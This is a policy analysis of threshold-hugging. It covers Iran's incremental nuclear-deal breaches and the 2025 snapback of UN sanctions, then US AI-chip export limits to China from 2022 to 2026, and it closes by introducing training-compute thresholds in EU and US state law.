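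In a letter of 8 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany said that Iran had started the dispute process only in July 2020, and that the other parties had never recognised an earlier attempt. Later that month, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) replied that Iran had complained formally on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal. Foreign ministers discussed the matter in July 2018 but did not resolve it, and Iran waited until May 2019 before taking what it calls "remedial measures".

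Iran seems to have the better argument on this point, because paragraph 36 does not require the other parties to recognise a complaint. Paragraph 26 helps Iran less than Iranian officials suggest. It records Iran's position without indicating that the other parties accepted it, though they could hardly claim surprise when Iran acted on it.

If Iran had the right to stop observing the limits, it did not breach the deal by exceeding them from 2019 onwards. Neither paragraph requires a proportionate response, so the same argument would cover enrichment to 60 per cent as well as to 4.5 per cent. But Iran still had obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including not to acquire nuclear weapons. Such a right also does not explain why Iran chose to enrich to 60 per cent, for which the European governments saw no credible civilian use.

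### Bargaining or a ratchet?

In some respects, Iran's conduct in 2019 was the opposite of salami tactics. Schelling's intruder pretends that each trespass is an accident and hopes that nobody will react. Iran announced its steps and wanted Europe to react with economic help. Brewer and Tabatabai (2019), in *Understanding Iran's Nuclear Escalation Strategy*, argue that Iran took such gradual, public steps to apply pressure, not to build a bomb quickly. They note that Iran also deliberately kept inspectors informed.

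Iran still had reason to keep each step small. Brookings thought a faster build-up could lose Iran the support of Russia and China, bring back UN sanctions or provoke a military attack. The steps had to be large enough to worry Europe but too small to unite it with the United States against Iran. Choosing steps that a rival will not punish severely is typical of salami tactics, even when the state announces the steps.

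Critics saw Iran's steps as a ratchet, because Iran could give up the surplus uranium but would keep what it had learned. The evidence for this view is strongest in centrifuge research. Iran called all its steps reversible, but Brewer and Tabatabai wrote that it "cannot erase the knowledge it has gained" from advanced machines. In Maass's terms, the chance of reversal was high for the surplus uranium and close to zero for the knowledge. By early 2022, American officials expected that even a full return to the deal's limits would leave breakout time well short of a year.

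That does not prove that Iran was seeking a weapon in 2019. Brookings noted that Iran could have shortened its breakout time fairly quickly by reinstalling thousands of old centrifuges from storage. Iran concentrated instead on advanced centrifuge research, which might take years. That research suited either a civilian programme or a government that wanted the option of a weapon later. Iran later used the advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

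The small excesses in uranium and heavy water, and the move to 4.5 per cent enrichment, are best understood as bargaining, because they changed little and Iran could have reversed them quickly. Centrifuge research changed what Iran could do, whatever its motive, and the loss of monitoring made it harder for others to judge Iran's progress.

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent gave Iran something to trade, and its stock of this uranium fell slightly in the winter of 2023–24, when Iran diluted some of it. But enriching to that level also left Iran days away from weapons-grade material. Until late 2024, the stock's growth fits salami tactics better than the steps of 2019 do, because it averaged only about 4 kg a month and Iran crossed no new limit when it had enough for one weapon, and later for four. From October 2024 to June 2025, growth averaged more than 30 kg a month, too fast to pass for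 a series of small steps.

Enrichment at Fordow changed from a bargaining move into a source of new capability. In 2019 Iran used only old centrifuges there and enriched uranium to less than 5 per cent. It later installed newer IR-6 centrifuges and began enriching to 60 per cent at the site in November 2022. By early 2025 Fordow was producing most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

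## How other states answered Iran's breaches, 2019–2026

Iran exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, but the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted did not return until September 2025. The deal had a procedure that could restore them in about two months. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) began this procedure in January 2020, but the parties soon agreed to suspend its deadlines. The E3 took the last step only seven weeks before their right to do so expired. By then Iran had built up nearly 50 times the permitted stock.

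### The dispute process and snapback

Complaints went first to the Joint Commission, in which Iran, the six powers and the European Union each had one vote. Its rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Annex IV*, required it to meet within a week of any party's request. It normally decided by consensus, so Iran could block a finding against itself. But Iran could not stop a complaint from moving to the next stage, because each stage had a time limit.

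| Stage | Time limit | If the complaint remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days | Any party can take it to the foreign ministers, and either side of the dispute can ask for an advisory board |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both | 15 days | It goes back to the commission |
| Joint Commission again | 5 days | The complaining party can stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or do both |
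| Security Council | 30 days | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted |

The parties could extend the first two stages by consensus. Otherwise sanctions could return 65 days after the first complaint.

The last stage is *snapback*. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015), a party could notify the Council of conduct that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt it within 30 days of the notice, six older resolutions came back into force. The complaining party could withdraw its notice during the 30 days if Iran resolved the problem.

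Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but the old ones would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to stop them, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution.

Exceeding one of the deal's numerical limits did not trigger anything by itself. A party first had to judge that the breach was significant, and neither the deal nor the resolution defined "significant". In principle, a government could invoke snapback over the 2.2 kg by which Iran's uranium stock exceeded its limit in July 2019, or overlook an excess of more than nine tonnes.

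Snapback was useful only against Iran. Iran could also have notified the Council, but that would only have brought back sanctions against itself. Its practical remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, as it did from 2019.

### Europe holds back in 2019

When Iran announced its first step in May 2019, the E3 and the EU urged it to "refrain from any escalatory steps". In July they said their commitment to the deal depended on Iran's full compliance.

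Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had little to offer Iran in return for compliance. In January 2019 they had set up INSTEX, a channel for trading with Iran without using dollars. They had hoped it would handle oil, but limited it to goods that American sanctions did not cover, such as food and medicine, and Erästö reports that it was still not operating at the end of the year. France proposed a credit line for Iran in exchange for full compliance and talks on longer-term limits. The credit line reportedly needed an American waiver, which the Trump administration would not grant.

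In November, after Iran's fourth step, the E3 threatened to begin the dispute process. Russia and China blamed the United States for the deal's decline. The United States responded with its own sanctions. For example, when Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, it ended a waiver that had protected foreign partners helping to convert the site to other uses.

### The dispute process begins and stalls

On 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran renounced its remaining limits, the E3 referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission. In a statement quoted in *Iran Nuclear Deal* (Brookes, Schaefer and Phillips, 2020), they said that Iran's actions had "increasingly severe and non-reversible proliferation implications" and rejected Iran's argument that the deal entitled it to reduce its compliance.

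If every stage had run to its time limit, the E3 could have notified the Security Council on 18 February, and UN sanctions could have returned by about 19 March. But the parties extended the first stage on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The commission met later that month and recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear work. It met again in September and December, and wider talks on restoring the deal took over in 2021.

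The E3 were using the process to bring Iran back into the deal, so they did not want to reach its last stage. Brookes and his colleagues at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, urged the E3 to go through with snapback, arguing that Iran would not negotiate a stricter agreement until the old one was clearly over. Iran has not signed a stricter agreement since sanctions returned in 2025, but the war that began five months later makes this a poor test of their argument.

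### The American attempt of August 2020

In August 2020 the United States tried to invoke snapback itself. It had to act before October, when UN restrictions on Iran's arms trade were due to expire (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026).

Only a "participant" in the deal could notify the Council, and President Trump had ended American participation in 2018. The US government pointed out that Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the participants, and argued that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change the text of a binding resolution. Most of the Council, including Britain and France, replied that a state was no longer a participant once it had left the deal. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the declaration.

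The resolution's wording gave the American argument some support. But accepting it would have let the state that first abandoned the deal use the deal's strongest remedy against Iran for responding to that withdrawal. The resolution let the complaining state judge whether Iran's breaches were significant, so opponents of snapback disputed that state's right to complain rather than the significance of the breaches.

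### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed them on 21 June. The fighting ended on 24 June.

These attacks did not enforce the deal's limits, because the deal's remedy for a breach was to restore sanctions and nothing in it authorised force. Israel had never been a party to it, and the United States had left it seven years earlier. Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States claimed collective self-defence, the right to help another state defend itself, and said it had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Iran called the attacks aggression. The E3 said they had no part in planning or carrying them out.

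Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), this broke Iran's safeguards agreement, the separate treaty that requires it to accept inspections.

### The European notification of August 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the right to invoke snapback would expire with it. Since the last stage took 30 days, the E3 had to notify the Council by mid-September.

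In July 2025 the E3 (the UK, France and Germany) offered Iran a single, limited extension of the deadline if it resumed direct talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. In a letter of 8 August the E3 (2025) said they were ready to invoke snapback unless Iran accepted the offer or reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, later called the offer "full of unrealistic preconditions", as quoted in ARY News' *UK, France and Germany urge Iran to agree deal*. He said the E3 were setting as preconditions what negotiations ought to produce, and asked for a short extension without conditions.

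On 28 August, the E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025) notified the Council of Iran's "significant non-performance" and listed breaches going back to 2019. The most serious was a stock of 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The list also included a heavy-water stock of 132.7 tonnes in February 2020, only 2 per cent over the 130-tonne figure. The E3 did not say which of these breaches would have been significant alone. In effect, they based the trigger on the breaches combined, although the deal did not require this.

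On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it, nine against, and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The old resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The United States and Israel welcomed the result.

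The restored resolutions were stricter than the deal. According to VOA's summary, they require Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and heavy-water work, forbid it to use ballistic missile technology, and bring back an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes.

### Two views of whether snapback was valid

Iran, Russia and China called the notification "null and void". The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231* (2025) sets out each side's letters.

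Russia argued that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the dispute process. But the deal let any party refer an issue to the commission without the others' consent. Because the commission worked by consensus, requiring a decision would have given Iran a veto. The E3 also said that the parties had agreed in early 2020 to allow more time, which suggests they thought the process had started. By the same reasoning about consent, Iran's disputed complaint of May 2018 was probably valid too.

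Iran also said that the E3 had not exhausted the process. This is a better point, because the deal called for a complaining party to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that process, and nobody had formally ended the 2020 extension. But the E3 could point to five years of meetings and to two draft agreements in 2022 that they said Iran had rejected. Under the resolution itself, snapback depended only on the notice and the Council's failure to act.

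Iran and Russia said that the E3 had lost the right to complain because they had not kept their own commitments. The E3 replied that they had kept sanctions lifted despite Iran's breaches. The resolution does not require a state to have kept its own commitments before it notifies the Council, so the E3 probably had the stronger case on the text.

No court has ruled on the dispute, and each government decides whether to apply the sanctions. The UN secretariat told member states that the old resolutions applied again, but Russia said there was no basis for reviving the committee that had supervised them. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had finished with the matter. The E3 therefore hold that Iran must stop enriching uranium altogether, while Iran, Russia and China hold that no UN limit on enrichment remains.

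### Why it took more than six years

The E3 delayed snapback largely because they wanted to save the deal. In 2019 Iran was still allowing full inspections, and it had said it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to American sanctions. Snapback would have given Iran grounds to abandon what remained of the deal. After President Biden took office in 2021, the E3 also had a real chance of bringing the United States back in, and they negotiated for that until the second draft agreement failed in 2022.

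The size of the penalty also made it hard to use. Snapback restored all six resolutions or none, so the E3 could not answer enrichment to 4.5 per cent with a few months of mild sanctions at the UN. They would have had to demand an end to all enrichment. Each of Iran's early steps looked small beside that, and salami tactics work best when the penalty is much larger than the breach. The deal did allow a complaining party to stop performing its commitments "in part", so the E3 could have responded more mildly with European sanctions. But Europe was trying to offer Iran more trade at the time, and new sanctions would have undercut the offer.

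Snapback would probably not have reversed much either. American sanctions were already severely damaging Iran's economy and had not stopped the breaches, so UN sanctions could add only limited additional pressure. The E3 expected to lose a lot by retaliating and had a low chance of undoing what Iran had done. Maass's model predicts that states in that position would accept the breaches.

These reasons explain why the E3 waited, but not why they acted in August 2025. If the E3 had been responding to the size of the breach, they would more likely have acted in April 2021, when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, or in 2022, when it had enough of that uranium for one weapon. By August 2025 the bombing had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

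The approaching expiry of Resolution 2231 best explains when the E3 triggered snapback. Reuters' *Iran, Europeans meet in Geneva as sanctions threat looms* (2025) described them as trying to revive diplomacy before they lost the power to restore sanctions. In their notice, the E3 said they were acting before the resolution ended. Their offer to postpone the deadline is stronger evidence, since it suggests they would have preferred to keep snapback as a threat. They could carry out the threat only once, so they had reason to keep it until it was about to expire.

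The loss of inspections after the June war also mattered, because it gave the E3 a serious new complaint and left them with less to lose. Iran had already withdrawn much of the cooperation they had been trying to protect. Without the October deadline, though, they might well have kept negotiating over the lost inspections.

A strictly numerical trigger would have avoided the delay, but it would have ended the deal in July 2019, when Iran was only about 1 per cent over the limit and could have reversed the breach within weeks. The E3's discretion let them avoid that outcome, but it also let them keep waiting once the breaches were serious.

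### War and a short-lived memorandum in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The main targets were military, including Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Nuclear sites were also hit during the war (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

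Trump said in August that the main goal was to prevent Iran from having a nuclear weapon, a much broader aim than holding Iran to the limits of the deal he had left in 2018. In November he told reporters he was "totally convinced" the strikes had been necessary. The Arms Control Association calls the attack illegal.

Iran struck back at targets including Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated talks. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum, described in the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

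In the memorandum, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed that Iran's enriched uranium should at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States undertook to end all sanctions, including those at the UN, but American officials who read a draft to journalists said that sanctions would be waived, not permanently ended, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum left any limit on future enrichment to a final agreement, which the two sides were to negotiate within 60 days.

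The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after Pakistan announced the agreement. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. American and Iranian officials still met in Doha to discuss carrying out the memorandum, but they never began the promised negotiations on a final agreement. The 60 days ended on 17 August without an extension, as MercoPress's *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports. Trump said Iran would not make the kind of deal he considered necessary. Iran said American violations had made the deadline meaningless within weeks of the signing.

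### Inspections in late 2026

By November neither Iran nor the United States was in a hurry to negotiate. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 31 October that Iran saw no need to meet the Americans at that stage. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. On 11 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. That position would not have ruled out the memorandum's minimum, which was dilution inside Iran.

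The IAEA reported on 13 November that its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since June 2025, most recently in September. The agency still gave Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as 440.9 kg, a figure that was 17 months old, although it would normally check such material every month. Inspectors had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where they believed Iran was storing highly enriched uranium, and they asked for access as soon as possible.

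The agency was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never visited. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began its attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

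Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It said it would meet its obligations in full once "legal and actual conditions" allowed. At the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November, Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would mean blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to allow access.

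Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in December that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). Iran's fear of attack is understandable after two wars, and inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets. But without inspections, no government can tell whether Iran is diluting its uranium, moving it or enriching it further, so even a new numerical limit would mean little in practice.

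## US limits on AI chip exports to China, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are export rules rather than a treaty, so the US government can change them without the agreement of China or anyone else. They bind the companies that sell the chips, above all Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market. Nvidia redesigned several chips to fall just outside the limits and lawfully sold them to China. This was threshold-hugging by a company. The US government knew the chips' specifications, so officials seldom had to work out whether Nvidia had cheated, as they did with Soviet tests and Russian missiles, but they did have to decide whether to move the limits.

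### Four measures of a chip

*Interconnect speed* is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for data from one another.

*Total processing performance* (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

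AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits gives about the same TPP for both. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992.

*Performance density* is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip reads from its memory, and it largely determines how fast the chip can run a trained model.

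The table gives approximate figures for the main Nvidia chips. The company made the A800, H800 and H20 for China.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

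The first restrictions came in August 2022, when the US government sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China and Russia without a licence. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The letter to Nvidia named the A100 and the forthcoming H100. According to Converge Digest, it also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

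On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a similar limit for all companies. According to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the limit covered only chips that both performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 4,800, and reached an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s. Officials would normally refuse a licence for such a chip.

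The rule restricted only chips that reached both the processing and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by reducing interconnect speed alone. The A800 appeared within weeks. It was an A100 with its interconnect speed cut by a third and its processing performance unchanged. The H800 followed in 2023, with more than three times the threshold for processing performance. Slower interconnects made both chips less efficient in very large groups, but buyers could recover some of the loss through careful programming.

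The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to the same view, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limit could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### October 2023: the H20

The 2023 revision dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

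The density test was meant to make the licence requirement harder to avoid. Suppose a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal pieces. Each piece has a TPP of only 1,600, and a buyer could wire the pieces back together. But each piece still has a density of 6, so all three need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required exporters to give notice before selling China certain data-centre chips that fell below the limit. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

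Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell just below the band, with a TPP of 2,368, about 1 per cent under 2,400. It used as much silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but had far less processing power, so its density was only 2.9. The notification zone had lowered the effective threshold from 4,800 to 2,400, and Nvidia hugged this lower threshold with the H20.

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so the limit did restrict training. But the rules no longer controlled interconnect speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100. The rules had never controlled memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100.

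A rough calculation shows why that matters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, stored in one byte each. To produce a token, which is a word or part of one, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory. The top speed for a single user is therefore

4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second on the H20, and 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 on the H100.

Generating each token takes only about two operations per parameter, and the H20 has enough processing power that it could do this for about 2,100 tokens a second. Its lower processing power therefore makes no difference when it serves one user. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading of the model for all of them, so processing power becomes the limit as the number of users grows. On these figures, which ignore the memory each conversation takes up, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. In training,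 where processing power matters most, the H100 could be more than six times as fast.

Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, but by early 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### April 2025: a licence requirement and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Those were the two capabilities that the 2023 limits had left unrestricted. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

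The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Since 2022 a separate rule had required a licence for chips going to any supercomputer in China that exceeded a set speed within a set volume, about 1,200 cubic metres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese firms had already broken this rule. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the institute as saying that the technology company Tencent had installed H20s in a training facility "very likely in breach" of it.

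If so, chips that Nvidia had sold lawfully were put to an unlawful use. A chip limit applies to each chip separately, so it cannot prevent a buyer from assembling thousands of them. The supercomputer rule did cover the chips' combined performance, but it applied only if the exporter knew what the buyer was building, and a buyer could stay within its wording by spreading the machines over a larger hall.

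In July, as part of a trade truce with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales despite the new requirement, according to Fortune (2025).

### January 2026: the H200

Six months later, the administration went much further by ending the presumption of refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), these chips still required a licence, but officials would consider each application on its merits. The rule named AMD's MI325X and the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

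This time the government seems to have set the limits to fit the chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, just under both limits. Memory bandwidth also had a published limit for the first time, though it was far above the H20's bandwidth.

An exporter gets the easier review only if the chips are already on sale in the United States and exports to China do not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen out military users, including those who would connect remotely.

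The United States also limits the total processing performance of each product exported to China to half of what its maker has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to export up to 500,000 to China. Because the cap counts all past shipments, a company gains nothing by dividing a large sale into small ones. A trigger that counted breaches cumulatively would deal with small breaches in the same way.

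Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, reports that the sales also face a 25 per cent tariff. That gives the US government a financial interest in approving them.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

These limits all applied to chip sales, but a Chinese company could also rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A commenter pointed this out after the 2022 rule. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and asked for suggestions, and it published a rule three years later.

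Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s.

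The rule covers some ways of getting round this number. It adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as a single system. It also covers changes of use, so an operator that imports chips to serve European customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers.

A Chinese company could still lawfully rent 700 H200s. Running for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips could do about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a fifth of the training compute at which EU law adds duties for a model's developer. The company might also rent similar amounts at several unconnected sites. Because such sites are poorly suited to training one large model but can easily run copies of a finished one, this limit too is likely to restrict training more than use.

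The table sets each limit beside the chips that fitted it.

| Date | Limit | Chips | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and interconnect of 600 GB/s, both required | A800 and H800, at 400 GB/s | Processing performance |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; notice required for some chips below that | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 | Memory bandwidth and interconnect |
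| April 2025 | Memory or interconnect bandwidth equal to the H20's | None; the letter was a response to the H20 | Chips slower on both measures |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | H200 and MI325X, both already on sale | Nothing outright, since every sale still needs a licence |
| November 2026 | Combined TPP of 12 million for Chinese and other embargoed customers | No single chip; about 758 H200s | Smaller rentals and unlinked sites |

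### Letters and warnings

In its letters of 2022 and 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a BIS rule, extended this power to supercomputers and chipmaking. BIS can use it wherever it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a forbidden use, a discretionary standard. An official can give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

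In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence forum in California that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular cut line so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the very next day. This threat to use discretion more aggressively was meant to deter threshold-hugging itself. A company that believed her would have stayed well below the limit, since seeking the last few per cent of performance might have meant losing the whole product.

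The H20 was a clear test of Raimondo's threat, which she did not carry out. The chip went on sale in 2024 and was still legal to export to China when she left office in January 2025. Her successors restricted it 16 months after her warning.

A letter takes effect faster than a rule. The 2022 letters came about six weeks before the published limits, and the 2025 letter applied from the day Nvidia received it. BIS has a good argument for acting quickly. It said in its 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

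But most of the delay came before officials decided to act. After setting the limits that each chip was designed around, BIS took a year to close the A800 gap with a rule and almost 18 months to close the H20 gap with a letter, which it could have sent at any time. Heise online also suggests that Chinese companies may have ordered more H20s because they expected the Trump administration to restrict the chip, and the delay would have given them time to stockpile.

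Discretion also does not guarantee a better limit. The August 2022 letter applied only to chips that matched the A100 on both performance and interconnect speed, so it already contained the gap that Nvidia used for the A800.

### The cost in predictability

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, but the 2025 letter made the product line "essentially useless" (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports*, 2025). Nvidia (2025) later reported a resulting charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, almost as much as its $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter.

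Some unpredictability may be useful, like Schelling's occasional booby trap, because a company that has lost $4.5 billion may stay further below the next limit. But it may equally conclude that complying with a published limit doesn't protect it, and focus on lobbying instead.

Companies that don't receive a letter can also be unsure what is restricted, whereas a published rule gives every company the same information at once. In October 2022 a questioner pointed out that computer makers whose machines used the restricted chips had not received letters. Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had sent any particular letter, and that the new published rule now governed.

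Published rules can be unpredictable too if the government stops enforcing them. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in January. This left companies unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, a requirement dating from 2023. BIS took a year to confirm, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they did. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule.

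The remote-access rule has added to the uncertainty. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal "contestable".

### Exposure to bargaining

The H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July 2025 as it had been in April, but the trade negotiation had changed. Officials had imposed the licence requirement by letter and could grant licences as they chose, so the administration could offer to relax it without changing any published limit. This made it a convenient concession, but using it as one weakened the original security argument, since Chinese negotiators could reasonably treat later restrictions as starting positions for bargaining.

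There was also a security case for selling. BIS justified the H200 policy as supporting American leadership in AI, and an administration could sincerely believe that the benefits of wider use of American chips outweigh the risk. But case-by-case review lets officials approve or refuse a sale for reasons that outsiders cannot easily check.

A numerical rule gives only limited protection against this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the H200 policy through a published rule without first asking for public comment, as the law allowed. Nor did BIS staff necessarily control what the bureau's rules said. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas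 data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been one of the main American negotiators in the trade talks with China.

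## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US state law

While US export rules limit the chips that companies can sell, the European Union, California and New York regulate the developers who train models on such chips, and use training compute to decide which developers owe extra safety duties. A developer can lawfully cross any of these thresholds and breaks the law only if it then neglects the duties, for example by not telling the regulator about its model. Threshold-hugging here means training a model just below the threshold to avoid the duties. The closest equivalent to salami tactics is passing the threshold through a series of small additions of compute without ever declaring the total.

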